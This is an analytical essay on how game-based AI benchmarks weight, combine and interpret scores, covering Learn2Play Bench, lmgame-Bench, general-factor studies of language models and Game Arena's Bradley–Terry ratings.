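*Learn2Play Bench*, from October 2026, measures how well agents learn from repeated attempts. It has 20 text games with hidden rules, some of them deliberately odd. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion, but hard work does not. After running several agents on the games, the researchers labelled five as challenge games: CatNip, DreamGarden, Mola Tea, RedEye and Roadside Observatory. Each challenge game has a weight of 3, and each of the other 15 has a weight of 1.

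The weights add up to 5 × 3 + 15 × 1 = 30. Each group therefore counts for half of the aggregate, each challenge game for 10% and each normal game for 3.3%. A model that scores 90 in every normal game and 50 in every challenge game gets 70, but would get 80 with equal weights.

The weight of 3 comes from the number of games in each group, not from a finding that challenge games are three times as hard. If only four games had ended up in the challenge group after the pilot runs, splitting the total equally between the groups would have required a weight of 4. A game that narrowly missed the challenge label would then have had a quarter of the influence of one that narrowly got it.

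Each game score is a percentage of a reference score, and what 100 means depends on the evidence for that reference:

| Type of reference | Games | Share of total weight | Meaning of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 14 | 60% | The best possible result, from a proof or an exact solver |
| Partial | 2 | 7% | A proved value, but possibly not the best |
| Estimated | 4 | 33% | The best result a search found, or a cap on the score |

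An estimated reference can be too low or too high. If the search behind it missed the best strategy, a better agent could score above 100. If it is a cap that no player can reach, even perfect play would score below 100. Three of the four estimated references belong to challenge games, so tripling those games' weight raises the share of the aggregate that is based on estimates from 20% to 33%.

DreamGarden, for example, has an estimated reference of 6,300. If the true maximum were 7,000, a result of 6,300 should count as 90 instead of 100, and the aggregate would be 1 point too high. The effect on the ranking would be smaller because the same correction applies to every agent. A 30-point lead in DreamGarden would shrink to 27, lowering the lead in the aggregate by 0.3 points. Estimated references therefore weaken the claim that an agent is at 80% of the maximum more than the claim that one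 agent beats another.

### Main results of Learn2Play Bench

Agents play each challenge game ten times in a row and each normal game five times, and the whole sequence is repeated three times from scratch. The peak score is the best result in a sequence, averaged over the three. The mean covers all attempts. Learning gain is the average of the last few attempts minus the average of the first few. Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode are harnesses, originally for programming:

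| | Peak | Mean | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human player in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 | +21.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 74.3 | 54.8 | +22.2 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max in OpenCode | 72.5 | 51.1 | +25.2 |
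| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenCode | 57.0 | 41.1 | +14.5 |
| Average of all human players | 43.6 | 31.2 | +10.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 |

*Learn2Play Bench* emphasises that the best people reach higher peaks than any agent, but its comparison makes people look stronger than they were. The first row takes the best of 21 to 30 students separately for each game, while the agents' peaks are averages over three sequences. Ten of the 11 models in OpenCode beat the average student.

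In some cases, the harness mattered as much as the model. Moving GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenCode to Codex raised its peak by 17 points, more than the gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3, which ranked sixth in OpenCode.

The researchers also compared five other ways of carrying experience from one attempt to the next, and a baseline that carried nothing over. With Kimi K3, keeping the full record of earlier attempts worked better than condensing it into lessons or rules. One agent using a condensing method tried one combination of gems, which failed, and then wrote a rule against a whole class of combinations it had never tried. With Opus 5, however, two of the condensing methods reached higher peaks than the full record.

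Among the models in OpenCode, Opus 5.5 had the highest peak and mean scores, but Qwen 3.8 Max improved most.

### When difficulty weights help

Giving hard tasks more weight helps separate strong models when they differ on those tasks and all score close to the maximum on the easy ones. If every model scores between 95 and 98 in 15 games and between 20 and 80 in five harder ones, the five harder games already determine most of the ranking under equal weights. Tripling the weight of those five widens the gaps between total scores, so rounding hides fewer of them.

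Giving harder games more weight also increases noise. If every game result has the same independent error, the weights in *Learn2Play Bench* make the aggregate's error about 15% larger than equal weights would. Its 20-game aggregate is therefore about as precise as an equally weighted aggregate of 15 games. More attempts at the heavily weighted games could make up for this, but every game gets three sequences.

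ARC-AGI-3's total score depends less on any one heavily weighted result than AgentBench's does. A model that plays a six-level game at human efficiency but fails the last level scores 71% on that game instead of 100%, which lowers its average over 55 games by about half a point. AgentBench has only eight tasks, and the most heavily weighted one has just 50 items.

A weight based on model scores also depends on which models the designers tried. AgentBench calculates its weights directly from those scores, and the recalculation above shows that the choice of models can reorder the top four. The weights in *Learn2Play Bench* depend on the agents used in the pilot runs, since other agents might have struggled with other games. In ARC-AGI-3, adding a model can't change another model's score, because the weights come from the level order and the references come from people, as in Atari.

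Difficulty weights aren't necessary to stop easy tasks from dominating. Web shopping dominates AgentBench's plain average because its scores are high, but its effect on the ranking depends on how much those scores vary between models, which is from 0.3 to 64.1. Scores on the card game and household task vary even more, from 0 to 74.5 and 0 to 78, but their averages are less than half the shopping average. Dividing each task's scores by its average therefore gives a point on either task more than twice the weight of a shopping point, although both tasks already separated the models at least as well. Designers worried about one task deciding the order could divide by the spread instead, or keep equal weights, as Game Arena does, and report the hard tasks separately.

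## lmgame-Bench: inferring from data what a game measures

A difficulty weight sets how much a game counts, but not which ability it counts towards. For SmartPlay and AI GameStore, people judged which abilities each game measures. The alternative is to check which other tests a game's results correlate with. If the models that do well at a box-pushing puzzle also do well at mathematics, and models that are good at language do no better at the puzzle than other models, the puzzle probably measures something that mathematics tests also measure.

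*lmgame-Bench* (2025) tries this with six well-known games. A later version by Hu, Huo and colleagues (2026), also titled *lmgame-Bench*, appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. The games are:

- Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one bad push can ruin a level
- Tetris, in which falling blocks have to form complete lines
- 2048, in which equal numbers merge on a grid
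- Candy Crush, in which swapping neighbouring sweets makes rows disappear
- Super Mario Bros., a platform game
- Ace Attorney, a courtroom drama in which the player looks for contradictions in testimony

### Support modules and the average score

Most models play these games badly from screenshots alone, and 40% of such runs did no better than random play. The researchers therefore added support modules that they can switch on or off. For the four grid games, a perception module reads the board from the game's software and gives it to the model as text. For the other two, OpenAI's o3 describes what is on the screen. A memory module stores recent moves and adds short reflections on them, which o3 also writes. With both modules, 86.7% of runs beat random play. (o3 is also one of the 13 models tested, and it came first.)

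Turning on one module at a time gives some evidence of what a game demands. In Sokoban, o4-mini placed 1.3 boxes on average without help, 1.3 with memory and 5.3 with perception, so its difficulty was reading the board. In 2048, GPT-4o went from 70 to 107 with memory but only to 73 with perception. Random play scores 100, so memory mostly stopped GPT-4o from playing worse than chance. A game of 2048 ends after ten turns in which nothing changes, and a model that cannot remember its last move may keep repeating a useless one.

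Lmgame Bench's *Leaderboard* ranks models by an average normalised score but doesn't show the formula. Dividing each result by the best result in that game among the top five models, and counting missing games as zero, gives averages within five points of all five listed. Grok 4 ranks third with 52 but has no result in two of the six games. Under the same rule, its average over the other four would be about 79, enough for second place.

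### Eight models on twenty benchmarks

To find out what the games measure, the researchers took eight of the models and ranked them on 20 established benchmarks of factual knowledge, physics, mathematics, coding, vision, language and puzzles. They then compared these rankings with the rankings in the games, using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. With eight models, ρ = 1 − Σd²/84. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

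*lmgame-Bench* reports that Sokoban goes with mathematics and coding, Tetris and 2048 with puzzle tests, Candy Crush with coding, and Ace Attorney with language. The researchers left out Super Mario because its results vary too much from run to run. The correlations below are recalculated from the published game scores with support modules and the published benchmark ranks. (The column heads in the rank table seem to be in the wrong order, since they would make o3 the worst of the eight on a general knowledge test. The ranks make sense in the order in which the paper lists the models elsewhere.)

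| | Language (LiveBench) | Mathematics (LiveBench) | Coding (Aider) | Puzzles (EnigmaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Tetris | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 2048 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Candy Crush | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Ace Attorney | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The table shows the reported pattern, and Ace Attorney correlates almost perfectly with the language test. But every correlation in the table is high. Tetris, which involves no language, correlates more strongly with the language test than with the mathematics test. As with AI GameStore's correlations, the models' overall strength may be the reason, since o3 is good at nearly everything and Llama 4 Maverick at very little. The difference between two correlations in the same row, such as 0.95 and 0.79 for Sokoban, could identify a shared skill, but eight models are far too few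 to estimate such a difference with any confidence.

LiveBench's mathematics test and two of the three vision tests rank the eight models in exactly the same order. A game's ranking therefore correlates equally with all three, so no analysis of the ranks can show whether the game has more in common with mathematics or with those vision tests.

The benchmark categories are also unreliable. Aider and BigCodeBench are both coding tests, but their model rankings have a correlation of −0.12, while Aider's correlation with the mathematics test Math 500 is 0.88. Whether a game is associated with "coding" therefore depends on which coding test the researchers used.

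Memorisation could also explain the close match between Ace Attorney and language, because the game's script is on the internet. The researchers asked models to reproduce the script, and those that came closest also ranked higher in the game. They then changed the names, paraphrased the text and told models to reason from the evidence. In the six models compared before and after these changes, the correlation with memorisation fell from 0.94 to 0.70 in strength. *lmgame-Bench* says the correlation disappeared, but 0.70 is still sizeable, although no longer statistically significant.

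### Four hidden features

The next step was a low-rank factor model. It describes each model by its scores on a few hidden features and each test by its weights on the same features:

result of model i on test j ≈ a_i1 × w_1j + a_i2 × w_2j + … + a_ik × w_kj

The researchers used four features and named each after the benchmarks with the largest weights in it: language and general knowledge, coding, puzzles, and physical reasoning. Ace Attorney had most of its weight on language, Sokoban on puzzles and physical reasoning, Tetris and 2048 on puzzles, and Candy Crush on coding and puzzles.

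Many different sets of features can fit the same results equally well. For example, if a test result is 3 × (feature A) + 1 × (feature B), and we define a new feature C as A + B, the result is also 3 × C − 2 × B. Only one of these versions may contain a feature that somebody would call "coding". *lmgame-Bench* narrows the choice by requiring each test to depend on few features, which makes the features easier to interpret but no more likely to be correct. It acknowledges that the features are not unique and may have no clear meaning.

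The four-feature model also has many parameters relative to its data. Eight language models and 25 tests (the 20 benchmarks and five games) give 200 ranks. The four features need 32 numbers for the language models and 100 for the tests, about two-thirds as many numbers as there are ranks.

### Predicting a game from other tests

The third analysis was a regression. In the conference slides *Lmgame Bench*, Hu, Huo and colleagues assume that a model's rank in a game is a weighted sum of its ranks on other benchmarks. They choose the weights that bring the predictions closest to the real ranks, but they don't allow a negative weight on any category, because being worse at mathematics should not make a model better at Sokoban.

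*lmgame-Bench* presents one set of five categories in the main text and another in an appendix. The table shows the largest weights in each case, and r is the correlation between predicted and actual ranks.

| | With language, physics, vision, mathematics, coding | r | With knowledge, puzzles, vision, mathematics, coding | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Coding 2.2, mathematics 2.2, physics 1.0 | 0.93 | Puzzles 2.4, mathematics 1.7, coding 1.5 | 0.98 |
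| Tetris | Coding 2.2, mathematics 2.0, language 1.8 | 0.83 | Puzzles 6.6, vision 1.0, coding 0.5 | 0.94 |
| 2048 | Mathematics 1.9, physics 0.3 | 0.25 | Puzzles 5.0 | 0.73 |
| Candy Crush | Physics 3.4, coding 2.5, mathematics 1.3 | 0.86 | Puzzles 3.3, knowledge 2.2, coding 1.6 | 0.91 |
| Ace Attorney | Language 3.4, mathematics 2.4, vision 1.0 | 0.85 | Puzzles 4.9, knowledge 1.6, mathematics 0.7 | 0.85 |

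From the first set, the paper concludes that mathematics and coding mainly drive the rankings in Sokoban, Tetris and 2048, and that language dominates Ace Attorney. Replacing language and physics with knowledge and puzzles changes most of these conclusions. The weight of mathematics in Tetris drops from 2.0 to almost zero, and the fit improves. Puzzles replace language as the dominant factor in Ace Attorney, with no change in fit. Only Sokoban keeps substantial weights on both mathematics and coding.

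The result for 2048 was weak from the start. Coding has a weight of zero even in the first set, and an r of 0.25 means the predictions account for about 6% of the variation in rank. The result is also odd because, in the published scores with support modules, the eight models rank in the same order on 2048 and Tetris, except that o1 and o3 swap the top two places. A regression on those scores could not fit Tetris well and 2048 badly, so the published fits probably used other runs.

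Weights shift like this when two benchmark categories rank the models in nearly the same way, because the regression can move weight from one to the other with little loss of accuracy. Since negative weights aren't allowed, one of the two often ends up with a weight of exactly zero, which makes it look as if that ability doesn't matter.

The good fits don't settle the question either. Each regression fits five weights and a constant to only eight ranks. Without the constraint, five sets of random numbers would on average explain 5/7 of the variation in eight results, which corresponds to an r of about 0.85. The constraint lowers that figure. The fair test, though, would be to predict the rank of a model that was left out of the fit. Aitchison and colleagues could do this for Atari-5 because they had 62 algorithms.

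### Training on one game

Training gives more direct evidence. If practice at Sokoban makes a model better at another task, the two must share something that the model can learn, whatever the correlations between models look like. The researchers took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and trained one copy on a simplified Sokoban with a single box and another on a tiny version of Tetris. These are the success rates in per cent:

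| | Before training | Trained on Sokoban | Trained on Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, same size as in training | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| Sokoban, larger board | 5.9 | 9.0 | 6.7 |
| Tetris, one type of block | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Blocksworld, described in words | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Blocksworld, drawn as a grid | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| BIRD (writing database queries) | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |
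| WebShop (online shopping) | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |

Training a model on Sokoban improved its performance on Tetris and on Blocksworld, a planning task about stacking blocks. It did not improve mathematics and may have harmed the writing of database queries, the closest task to coding among those tested. Yet mathematics and coding are the two abilities that correlate with Sokoban scores across models. The mathematics result is weak evidence because the model already solved almost 90% of the test, GSM8K, but training on GSM8K also brought little or no improvement in Sokoban.

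Practice at Sokoban raised the model's Blocksworld score by 20 percentage points when the problem was shown as a grid, but not at all when it was described in words, although the blocks and rules were the same. The practice may have taught the model to read text grids as much as to plan.

The answer format explains part of the other gains. For every figure in the table, the prompt required the model to write out its thoughts before each move. Without that requirement, the untrained model scored 21.1 in Sokoban and 37.9 in WebShop, far above its 11.3 and 7.0 in the table. Much of the apparent transfer to shopping could therefore be the model getting used to an awkward format. Format alone does not explain the gain in grid Blocksworld, where the trained model's 29.5 is more than twice the untrained model's score in either format.

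### Is there more than one ability?

The high correlations in *lmgame-Bench* raise the question of whether language models have separate abilities that a suite could measure. Psychologists faced the same question about people in 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that those who did well on one mental test tended to do well on the rest. One general factor typically explains 40–60% of the variation in human test scores.

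Researchers look for such a factor in two ways. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most between models, then the next one that is uncorrelated with it, and so on. Factor analysis is similar but first sets aside variation specific to a single test.

The first study of language models, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023), analysed 29 models and found three factors, labelled comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The largest explained 33% of the variation the tests shared. With so few models, the fit was well below the usual standard.

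Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analyzed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. A general factor behind all 12 tests plus a weaker one for knowledge and reading fit the data. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation. A single factor did not fit well enough, and neither did two ordinary factors, which correlated at 0.78.

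Later studies mostly agree. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds a single factor behind ten common benchmarks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70% of the variation, but up to three exceed what random data would produce. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports the highest share of all, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* the lowest of the recent ones:

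| | Models | Tests | Share of the largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Up to 39 | About 50% |

The first component's share of the variation falls as the number of tests rises, partly because of arithmetic. If every pair of k tests has the same correlation r, that share is (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k. With r = 0.5, it is 60% for five tests and 51% for 39. A larger collection is also likely to include more unusual tests. A percentage from five popular benchmarks is therefore a poor guide to the percentage for a varied game suite.

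### Size, release date and what developers work on

A general factor across models does not necessarily reflect a single ability within each model. Among children aged 4 to 14, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and more years of schooling. Language models differ in size and release date much as children differ in age, and newer models are better at almost everything.

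Krakauer tested this by removing the trend over time from each score. The share of variation explained by the first component fell from 90% to 77%, so release date accounts for only part of that component. Krakauer also argues that models are becoming more specialised, because the first component explains 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024 but 64% among the four released after September 2024. With only four models, there can be at most three components, so the first would explain at least a third of the variation, and usually much more, even if the scores were random.

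Seven of the ten correlations between tests turn negative once the general component is removed, and the ten average −0.24. This adds little evidence for specialisation, because the method produces almost the same average by itself. When five tests have nearly equal weights in the component, what remains of each model's scores must add up to about zero, which forces the average correlation to about −1/4. The individual pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics and hard science questions are still positively correlated (0.59), as are school arithmetic and programming (0.53).

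Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, suspects that the general factor is largely a stand-in for model size. In an ordinary factor analysis of 19 reasoning tasks, one factor accounts for 72% of the shared variation. Kearns's own model, which adjusts for size and lets scores level off near the top and bottom, gives two main factors with 41% and 36%. However, the same model without the size adjustment gives 41% and 37%. The dominant factor therefore split because of the levelling-off, and both new factors still correlate with size. Subtracting the effect of size from the scores lowers the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, which leaves a good deal for a general factor to explain.

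Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, distinguishes two explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on every task. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

The best clue in Epoch AI's data is a second component, which is barely larger than chance would produce. Models score high on it if they are good at using computers and doing simulated office work but comparatively poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The top five are all Claude models and the bottom five are all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a result. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world. The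 Sokoban experiment provides similar evidence on a much smaller scale, since practice helped with some tasks but not with others that correlate with Sokoban across models.

Games appear on both components. Balrog, a suite of games, has one of the larger weights on the general component. Factorio, a game about building factories, is among the seven benchmarks that define Claudiness.

### What this means for six ability scores

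If a suite reports planning, memory and four other abilities, and one factor explains most of the variation, the six scores will largely repeat the total. If every pair of scores correlated at 0.8, each score would correlate at 0.91 with the average of all six. A designer could drop five of them and still get nearly the same ranking.

The reason to report six scores is the differences between them, and those are much harder to measure than the scores themselves. Suppose that 90% of the variation in each score is real and 10% is noise, and that all scores vary equally. For the gap between two abilities, the real share is

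(0.9 − correlation) / (1 − correlation)

If the two abilities correlate at 0.5, 80% of the variation in the gap is real, but at 0.8 only half is. A claim that a model plans better than it negotiates would then rest on a gap that is half noise, even though both scores are quite reliable. Using more games per ability would help, as would publishing an error margin for the gap as well as for each score.

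Designers can also check whether tests of the same ability correlate more strongly than tests of different abilities. For benchmarks in general, the difference is small. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.79 within categories such as mathematics or coding and 0.68 between categories. (Its description of the method gives the two figures the other way round.) Epoch AI also warns that tests covering many years of models correlate more, because a model from 2019 scores lower than one from 2025 on almost any test. People who consult a capability profile are usually choosing between models of similar strength, which the general factor separates least. Correlations among only those models would be a more useful check, but there are seldom enough models to calculate them.

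The choice of games limits what a profile can reveal. Epoch AI found its second component because the data included office work, computer use and Factorio alongside mathematics and vision. A suite of six grid puzzles would probably not have revealed it, even if its designers had listed many abilities.

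## Game Arena: one rating from head-to-head play, six abilities from expert ratings

Game Arena is a platform where language models play games against each other. Google DeepMind runs it with Kaggle, a data science competition site. In September 2026 Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues published separate results for chess, poker and Werewolf. They planned to combine such results into one rating, but they also wanted summaries that show a model's skills separately and avoid "a single opaque score". In November Plomecka and colleagues published both a rating for each of 39 models across ten games and a profile of six abilities based on expert ratings.

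### From 147,015 matches to one rating

Five of the ten games are board games in which both players see everything: chess, checkers, Four in a Row (a version of Connect Four), Dots and Boxes, and Lines of Action, where players try to join all their pieces into one group. Poker, Dark Hex and Bargaining hide some information from the players. In Dark Hex, players try to connect two sides of a board without seeing the opponent's stones. In Bargaining, two players divide books, hats and basketballs without knowing what the items are worth to the other player. In the last two games, two copies of the same model play as a team. One copy gives one-word clues in Word Association and the other guesses, while in Coin Game they collect coloured coins without communicating.

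Each match becomes one record, in which a model scores 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. A poker match lasts 100 hands and still produces a single record. Even so, poker supplied 29,932 records and chess only 8,838, so in a simple pool poker would count more than three times as much as chess. Plomecka and colleagues therefore give each record in game g the weight

w_g = 1 / N_g

where N_g is the number of records in that game. The weights in every game then add up to 1, and one chess match counts as much as 3.4 poker matches.

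They fit a single Bradley–Terry model to all the weighted records. The fit looks for strengths γ at which every model's weighted score equals the score that the strengths predict:

W_i = sum over opponents j of N_ij × γ_i / (γ_i + γ_j)

W_i is model i's weighted score and N_ij is the weighted number of its matches against j. If a model scores more than predicted, the algorithm raises its strength, and it repeats this for all models until predicted and actual scores match. The researchers then convert the strengths to Elo. Only differences in Elo are meaningful, so they fix the scale by holding the average rating of 15 unchanged models constant across releases.

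An earlier suite of nine games used the same weights. Costarelli, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *GAMEBENCH*, found that GPT-4 came last of seven players, behind random play, mostly because of one game, and they questioned their own method as a result. (They name the game as Sea Battle and write that GPT-4 lost every match. In their table of average scores, GPT-4 has 0.20 in Sea Battle and zero in a different game, Air, Land, Sea.)

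### What a win leaves out

Ignoring margins keeps one freak result from dominating the total the way Video Pinball did in Atari, but it also throws information away.

Margins of victory can add information to poker ratings, but they can also distort them. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ranked ten models by the number of big blinds (a standard compulsory bet) they won per 100 hands. Grok 4 came third with 27.1, although it had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. It ranked that high because it won by large margins against a few opponents, above all GPT-5 mini, which it beat in 90% of their matches. GPT-5 mini lost 94.9 big blinds per 100 hands, by far the worst result, yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Counting matches won instead of chips makes Grok 4 look weaker and GPT-5 mini look stronger.

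It also changes what a player should aim for. The poker prompt tells models to maximise their expected chip winnings. A strategy that loses one big blind in 60% of matches and wins ten in the other 40% gains an average of 3.4 big blinds per match. That strategy is good by the prompt's standard but has a losing record on the leaderboard.

The conversion distorts Bargaining more. Both players gain from a deal and get nothing without one. But their recorded scores always add up to 1, so a deal that is good for both earns them no more in total than no deal. If the winner is the player with the higher payoff, a model that accepts 9 points while its opponent gets 10 loses, and it would have scored better by refusing the deal and drawing 0–0.

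A model can also lose for reasons other than bad play. In the chess rules that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues describe, a model loses if it fails four times in a row to name a legal move. In poker, a second illegal action counts as a check or a fold. A rating built from the results does not distinguish these failures from poor strategy.

### First overall and last in Dots and Boxes

Gemini 4 Carbon leads the November ranking by 63 points. The table shows the top five models' ratings and their ranks in each game, out of 39 models except where noted:

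| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 424.1 | 361.1 | 356.1 | 313.3 | 283.6 |
| Chess | 1 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 9 |
| Checkers | 1 | 11 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Four in a Row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 16 |
| Dots and Boxes | 39 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Lines of Action | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Bargaining | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Dark Hex | 2 | 4 | 12 | 18 | 3 |
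| Coin Game | 2 | 6 | 15 | 9 | 1 |
| Word Association (37 models) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Poker (28 models) | – | – | – | 1 | 3 |

Carbon is first in six games, second in two and last in Dots and Boxes, where players draw lines between dots and score by completing squares. Its interval there overlaps with those of the four models above it, so it may not be the worst player, but it is clearly near the bottom. Going by the ratings for that game, it would score about 15% on average against the other 38 models.

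Doing badly at one game has a limited effect on the overall rating because a model can do no worse than lose every match. Carbon's excellent results elsewhere can therefore make up for its failure in one of the nine games. Letting strong games offset a weak one is defensible, but the overall rating then doesn't predict results in any particular game. Carbon's 68-point overall lead over Claude Fable 5.2 corresponds to an expected score of 60%, but the two models' chess ratings imply 87% for Carbon and their Dots and Boxes ratings imply 0.5%.

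Carbon used 46,326 tokens per turn in Dots and Boxes, more than twice as many as any other model. It may have run into a technical limit rather than misjudged the board, but we can't tell which from the rating alone.

The top three models also have no poker results, because the public poker data end on 8 October. The fit leaves out missing games, which is fairer than counting them as zeros, as the lmgame-Bench leaderboard appears to do. Carbon therefore leads without having played poker, one of the ten games. Earlier Gemini models are a poor guide to how it would have done, because their poker ranks range from fifth to last of 28.

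### Equal ratings, opposite strengths

In the first release, which covered 23 models, Claude Opus 5 had a rating of 247.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol had 243.3. Such a small difference suggests two models that are about equally good at everything. Their 378 direct matches in the November data show otherwise. The last column gives each game's share of the total weight in this pairing, recalculated from the number of matches and the 1/N_g weights:

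| Game | Opus 5 wins | Draws | Sol wins | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | 82 | 0 | 118 | 32% |
| Coin Game | 7 | 26 | 7 | 17% |
| Dark Hex | 25 | 0 | 15 | 15% |
| Dots and Boxes | 28 | 0 | 8 | 14% |
| Lines of Action | 14 | 1 | 3 | 9% |
| Chess | 0 | 0 | 8 | 4% |
| Bargaining | 2 | 12 | 8 | 4% |
| Four in a Row | 8 | 0 | 2 | 3% |
| Checkers | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| Total | 170 | 39 | 169 | 100% |

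Opus 5 dominates four of the five board games, with 54 wins, one draw and 13 losses, but loses every chess game. Sol is better at poker and Bargaining. The totals are nearly equal, at 170 wins to 169, so they don't show these differences.

These differences may partly reflect how much each model reasoned. Opus 5 used 1.7 to 2.9 times as many reasoning tokens per turn as Sol in the four board games it won, and Sol used more than twice as many as Opus 5 in poker and Bargaining. In chess, where Sol won every time, the two used similar amounts. A developer might therefore change a model's apparent strengths by changing how long it thinks in each game.

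By November Sol's rating had fallen to 221.8, while Opus 5's was 248.2. Neither model had changed, but new models had joined and more matches had taken place, and a rating always depends on the pool of opponents.

### Why equal weights are not equal

The 1/N_g rule gives the games equal weight over the whole dataset, but not for each pair of models. In this pairing, poker counts 16 times as much as checkers, as the last column of the table shows.

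The reason is the schedule. Playing every pair the full number of times would have taken 384,200 matches, so Plomecka and colleagues use a scheduler that fits a separate Bradley–Terry model to each game as results come in. Once the fit shows with more than 95% confidence which of two models is better at that game, the scheduler starts to assign them fewer matches against each other. This reduced the total by 62% and saved about $2.4 million in model fees. In a replay of an old chess tournament, the scheduler used 1,462 of the 6,120 matches and put 98.9% of the pairs in the same order as the full tournament, which suggests that little ranking accuracy was lost within a single game.

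Across games, though, the schedule affects the rating. In an invented example with two games of equal N_g, model X scores 95% against model Y in game A and 50% in game B. With the same number of matches in both games, X's combined score is 72.5%, which corresponds to a lead of 168 Elo points. If the scheduler instead stops game A after two matches because the result is obvious, and plays 40 in game B, the combined score drops to 52% and the lead to 15 points, even though X plays exactly as well as before.

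Plomecka and colleagues found a sizeable effect of this kind in a simulation. They removed each model and put it back as a newcomer, using a scheduler that stopped one-sided pairings earlier than the live system had. The top three models' ratings ended 61 to 71 points below their published values, a difference they traced to the allocation of matches, not to luck. Carbon leads second place by 63 points, so the size of its lead depends on the schedule as well as on play, even if the ranking stays the same.

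Some games also separate models more than others. The tenth-ranked player would score about 98% against the thirtieth in chess but about 60% in Bargaining, so a chess result moves ratings much more. The games therefore have equal nominal weights but unequal effective weights, as in the Human Development Index. Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge that they weight games equally regardless of how well each one separates models and how much it overlaps with the others. The overlap matters here because the five board games hold half of the nominal weight. The next section covers methods for dealing with redundant games.

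### Six other ways to combine the same matches

Plomecka and colleagues recalculated the ranking under six other rules. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 − 2 × (share of pairs in the opposite order), so identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1. With 39 models there are 741 pairs:

| Rule | Pairs reversed | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| All records pooled, without game weights | 20 | 0.946 |
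| Equal weight for each pair of models | 22 | 0.941 |
| Average of win probabilities fitted game by game | 22 | 0.941 |
| Average of the ranks in each game | 23 | 0.938 |
| Equal weight for each category of games | 30 | 0.919 |
| Average of actual win rates in each game | 31 | 0.916 |

Dropping the 1/N_g weights changes the ranking least. The weights are meant to keep one game from dominating the rest, but with these match counts they hardly affect the order. Ranking by actual win rates instead changes the order most, perhaps because win rates ignore the strength of opponents, and the scheduler gives models more matches against opponents of similar strength.

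The same four models fill the top four places under all the rules except equal categories, which puts GPT-5.5 fourth and GPT-6 Astra fifth. First place is less certain. Averaging the ranks in the earlier table over the games each model played gives 4.8 for Argon, 5.1 for Astra, 5.4 for Carbon and 5.8 for Fable 5.2. Carbon drops to third because it placed 39th in Dots and Boxes, although its ranks in the other eight games average 1.25. Whether Carbon is the best player in the suite therefore depends on how heavily that one game should count.

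Leaving out one game at a time reverses the order of 10 to 26 pairs of models (tau from 0.973 down to 0.930), and the same four models stay on top each time. This is a mild test, since removing one board game still leaves four others. Removing all five together, or adding three more negotiation games, would better show how much the ranking depends on the choice of games.

Below the top, the ranks of many models are uncertain. Plomecka and colleagues resampled the matches 500 times, which gave 95% intervals about 14 points wide on average. These intervals separate 691 of the 741 pairs of models, but only 11 of the 38 pairs that are next to each other in the ranking. The 11 models from 14th to 24th place are within 34 points of each other, so the best of them would be expected to score only 55% against the worst, and their exact ranks give a buyer little reason to choose one over another.

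The intervals cover only luck in the matches, not the schedule, the choice of games or the software that passes the game to the model. Between the two releases, the researchers re-tested eight models with an updated version of that software, and those models' ratings rose by 21 to 101 points. The ratings of the 15 models they didn't re-test changed by −27 to +19 points. For some models, then, the software changed the rating by more than the gap between first and second place.

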